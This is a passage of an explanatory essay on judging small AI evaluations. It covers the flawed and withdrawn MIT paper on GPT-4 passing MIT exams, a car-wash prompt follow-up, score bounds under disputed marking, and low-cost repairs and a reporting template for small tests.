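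| GPT-4 grading its own answers | All questions | Probably raises the score |
| Two inputs swapped in the code for prompts without examples | Every such prompt in the retry program | Probably lowers the score |

The worked examples were supposed to be similar questions from the same collection, but the collection contained near-copies, so the prompt sometimes included the solution to the question GPT-4 was about to answer. The program also swapped two inputs, so the exam question appeared in place of an expert's name, and the name appeared as the question.

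The figure of 15 comes from the published code. The program used three expert roles and could try up to three prompts and two rounds of self-critique for each. GPT-4 graded every answer against the official solution, and the program moved on to the next prompt only when the grade was too low. One of the self-critique prompts described the previous answer as incorrect. The model never saw the solution at this stage, but whether it got another attempt depended on a grade based on that solution.

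Suppose GPT-4 can't answer a question, and the grader passes 5% of wrong answers. If the 15 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. If the grader passes 20% of wrong answers, the chance is 96%. On multiple-choice questions, which made up 16% of the test, guessing at random among four options gives a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 15 attempts. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true chances would be lower, but retrying like this can still turn a mediocre score into a nearly perfect one.

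### What the students' re-run adds

Chowdhuri and colleagues also re-ran GPT-4 on the questions without worked examples or retries. Of the 96 new answers that people had graded when they posted an update, about 58% were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. The fair comparison is with the paper's 90% for GPT-4 alone rather than its 100%. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives 62.5% for the re-run. The two figures could easily differ because grading was still under way.

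Even if every answer in the unclear group counted as correct, the score would be 68%, with a 95% interval that reaches about 76%, well short of 90%. If GPT-4 answered about as well in both runs and, as a grader, passed every right answer, it must also have passed roughly 70% to 75% of the wrong ones.

The re-run has some of the same weaknesses as the tests in earlier sections. The students graded the answers after publishing their criticism, with help from volunteers with PhD-level expertise, and they hadn't double-checked the grades. They don't say whether the 96 questions, a third of the test, were chosen at random, so those questions may have been harder than the rest. But they published the code and the grading spreadsheet and invited corrections, so others could find their mistakes. The 58% is a rough figure, but the criticisms about the unsolvable questions and the retry loop don't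 depend on it.

On 24 June, nine days after the paper was posted, three MIT professors who were among its 15 authors issued a statement, quoted by Wccftech (2023). It said that Iddo Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many of his co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed correcting. According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarizes a Chronicle of Higher Education article, one of the professors added that MIT's instructors hadn't given permission to use their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had. Drori withdrew the paper the same day, citing the lack of permission to release the data and a model trained on it, so someone who read only the withdrawal notice wouldn't know that the perfect score was wrong.

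The professors ended their statement with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree," but the audit hadn't shown that. 新智元 reports that Chowdhuri said he was criticizing the method, not claiming that language models couldn't pass MIT's courses. An audit that discredits the evidence for a claim leaves the claim unproven, and showing that the claim is false takes a better test. There is little reason to run one now because GPT-4 is long out of date.

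### A pilot that its author partly corrected

A re-analysis can also uphold a small test's result. Jo described the first car wash study as a pilot, but cited the four-step instruction's 85% success rate to support the design of InterviewMate, an interview coaching product whose prompt included that instruction.

Jo published the follow-up about ten days later. The narrow finding held on the newer model, and the instruction alone also succeeded in all 100 runs of an extra check. For that question, prompt and model, the 95% interval for the success rate is 96% to 100%. Because the model had changed, this doesn't confirm the original 85%, but it makes it unlikely that the instruction's success in 20 runs was due to chance.

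The original experiment used a 10-line prompt, but the product's real prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, including instructions that encouraged the model to give its conclusion first. The model mostly failed with the real prompt, and Jo withdrew the wider claim that the experiment had validated the product's design.

The logs showed that another failure had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The product compared each question with a list of stored ones, and a programming error made "should i walk or drive" match "tell me about yourself" because both are 22 characters long. The product then returned a stored answer without calling the model. The score wouldn't have distinguished this error from a reasoning failure.

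Jo did this alone, so the follow-up isn't independent. It is more convincing than most self-checks because its main result went against Jo's own product.

### Three disputed answers

A reader who can't settle which answers are right can still work out the lowest and highest possible scores. Suppose someone re-scores the puzzle-writer's 20 answers and disputes three of the 17 passes, but agrees with the other 14 and with the three failures. The score is then between 14 and 17 out of 20, or 70% to 85%.

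That range covers only the disagreement about marking, and sampling error widens it. The Wilson interval is 48% to 85% for a score of 14 and 64% to 95% for a score of 17, so the model's success rate on puzzles of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 95%, even if all 20 puzzles come from separate scenarios.

For each claim, the reader can count how many of the 17 passes would have to become failures before the claim no longer held.

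| Claim | Lost passes needed to defeat it | Survives the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved at least one puzzle | 17 | Yes |
| It solved more than half of these 20 | 7 | Yes |
| It beat the average of 14 that people scored on these 20 | 3 | No |
| It solves more than half of such puzzles in general | 3 | No |
| It solved at least 80% of these 20 | 2 | No |

The fourth claim fails narrowly, because getting 14 passes instead of 15 reduces the lower limit of the interval from 53% to 48%. "No" here means the result no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

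Dropped puzzles widen the range. If she wrote 25 puzzles and left out five failures, the lowest possible score is 14 out of 25, or 56%. The highest is still 17 out of 20, or 85%, which assumes that she was right to drop all five. The model solved more than half of the puzzles either way, so that claim doesn't depend on how the dispute over marking and exclusions is resolved.

### Repairs on a small budget

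A tester with little money should first add the control that could reverse her claim. The costs below assume that people's time costs $20 an hour and each model answer costs 25 cents. Prices vary widely, so the differences between the rows matter more than the exact amounts.

| Repair | Work for the 20-puzzle test | Rough cost | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | An outsider marks 20 answers in an hour | $20 | All of them |
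| Repeated runs | Four more runs of each puzzle | $20 | How often this model solves these puzzles |
| Other models | Two more models, five runs each | $50 | Anything about language models in general |
| New scenarios | 16 new scenarios, at 90 minutes each to write and check | $480 | How well the model does on this kind of puzzle |
| Human participants | 30 people for 90 minutes | $900 | Any comparison with people |

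Re-scoring comes first for every claim because it takes little effort and because the other repairs are wasted if the answer key is wrong. It may be the only repair needed for an existence claim.

After that, the order depends on the claim. If the claim is about how often one model solves the existing puzzles, repeated runs should come next. If it is about that kind of puzzle in general, the tester should go straight to new scenarios, even though they cost 24 times as much, because more runs of the same few scenarios would add little evidence. A claim about language models in general needs the new scenarios and then the other models.

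Human participants come last because they are expensive and because a later change to the puzzles would mean testing them again. At ARC Prize's rate of $115 a session, 30 people would cost $3,450. Before paying, a tester can check whether someone else's comparison group is suitable. Martínez reassessed GPT-4's bar exam percentile this way, without running the model again. A tester who can't afford new participants can also drop the comparison with people.

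### Would strict standards silence pilot work?

One objection to these standards is that hardly any individual can meet them all, and useful observations would go unpublished if everyone tried. The car wash question began as one person's post on the social network Mastodon. He had asked four chatbots, and all four told him to walk. He had no plan, repeated runs or baseline. Waiting until he had 30 scenarios and 30 human participants would still have been a mistake, because his post led to larger studies that confirmed the failure and examined its causes.

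The objection is right about publishing, but it doesn't justify a broad conclusion. The post needed only to report what four chatbots had answered. The MIT paper had 288 questions and 15 authors, so small size wasn't its problem. A careful reader of either needs a claim no broader than the evidence and enough of the record to check it.

Official guidance also allows for modest tests. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks describes them as particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. The Network tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost and considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

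A small test can be quite persuasive if the people running it hold opposing views. In the summer of 2023, Scott Aaronson and Ernest Davis tested GPT-4, with two add-ons for calculation, on science problems. Aaronson, in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, calls this an "adversarial collaboration", because he was enthusiastic about language models and on leave to work for OpenAI, while Davis was often sceptical of the company's claims. Neither was an independent scorer, but each had a reason to catch the other's generous or harsh marks, and this arrangement takes no more effort than working with a friend who agrees.

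Aaronson and Davis (2023) also made it possible for others to re-score their test. *“Motivated” Numerical Science Problems* includes 21 of the problems, with worked solutions and the output of both systems. The record is imperfect (the end date of the experiments is given as "August ??"), but readers can check a mark they doubt.

### A template for reporting a small test

The puzzle-writer could report everything a reader needs in nine lines. The details here are invented where earlier sections left them open.

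| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | This model version solved more than half of the puzzles in one set |
| System | Exact version, provider, date, prompt and reasoning setting |
| Items | 25 puzzles from four scenarios, with five dropped after the model failed them |
| Attempts | One prompt, one run per puzzle |
| Scoring | Marked by the tester, with three passes disputed by a second marker |
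| Comparison | No people and no other models |
| Stake | No link to the developer, but the tester hoped for a high score |
| Result | 14 to 17 out of 20, or 14 to 17 out of 25 if the dropped puzzles count as failures |
| Records | A link to every puzzle, answer and mark, including the dropped ones |

An honest summary for the top of the post might read as follows:

In one run, this model solved between 14 and 17 of 20 scheduling puzzles, depending on how strictly one marks three of its answers. The tester, who also wrote the puzzles, left out five others that the model had failed. Even with those included and the strictest marking, the model solved more than half. The puzzles come from only four scenarios, and no people or other models have tried them, so the result doesn't show how often the model would solve new puzzles or how it compares with a person.

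A one-sentence summary should give the lowest defensible figure, as in "The model solved at least 14 of the 25 puzzles in a small test that its author ran and marked."
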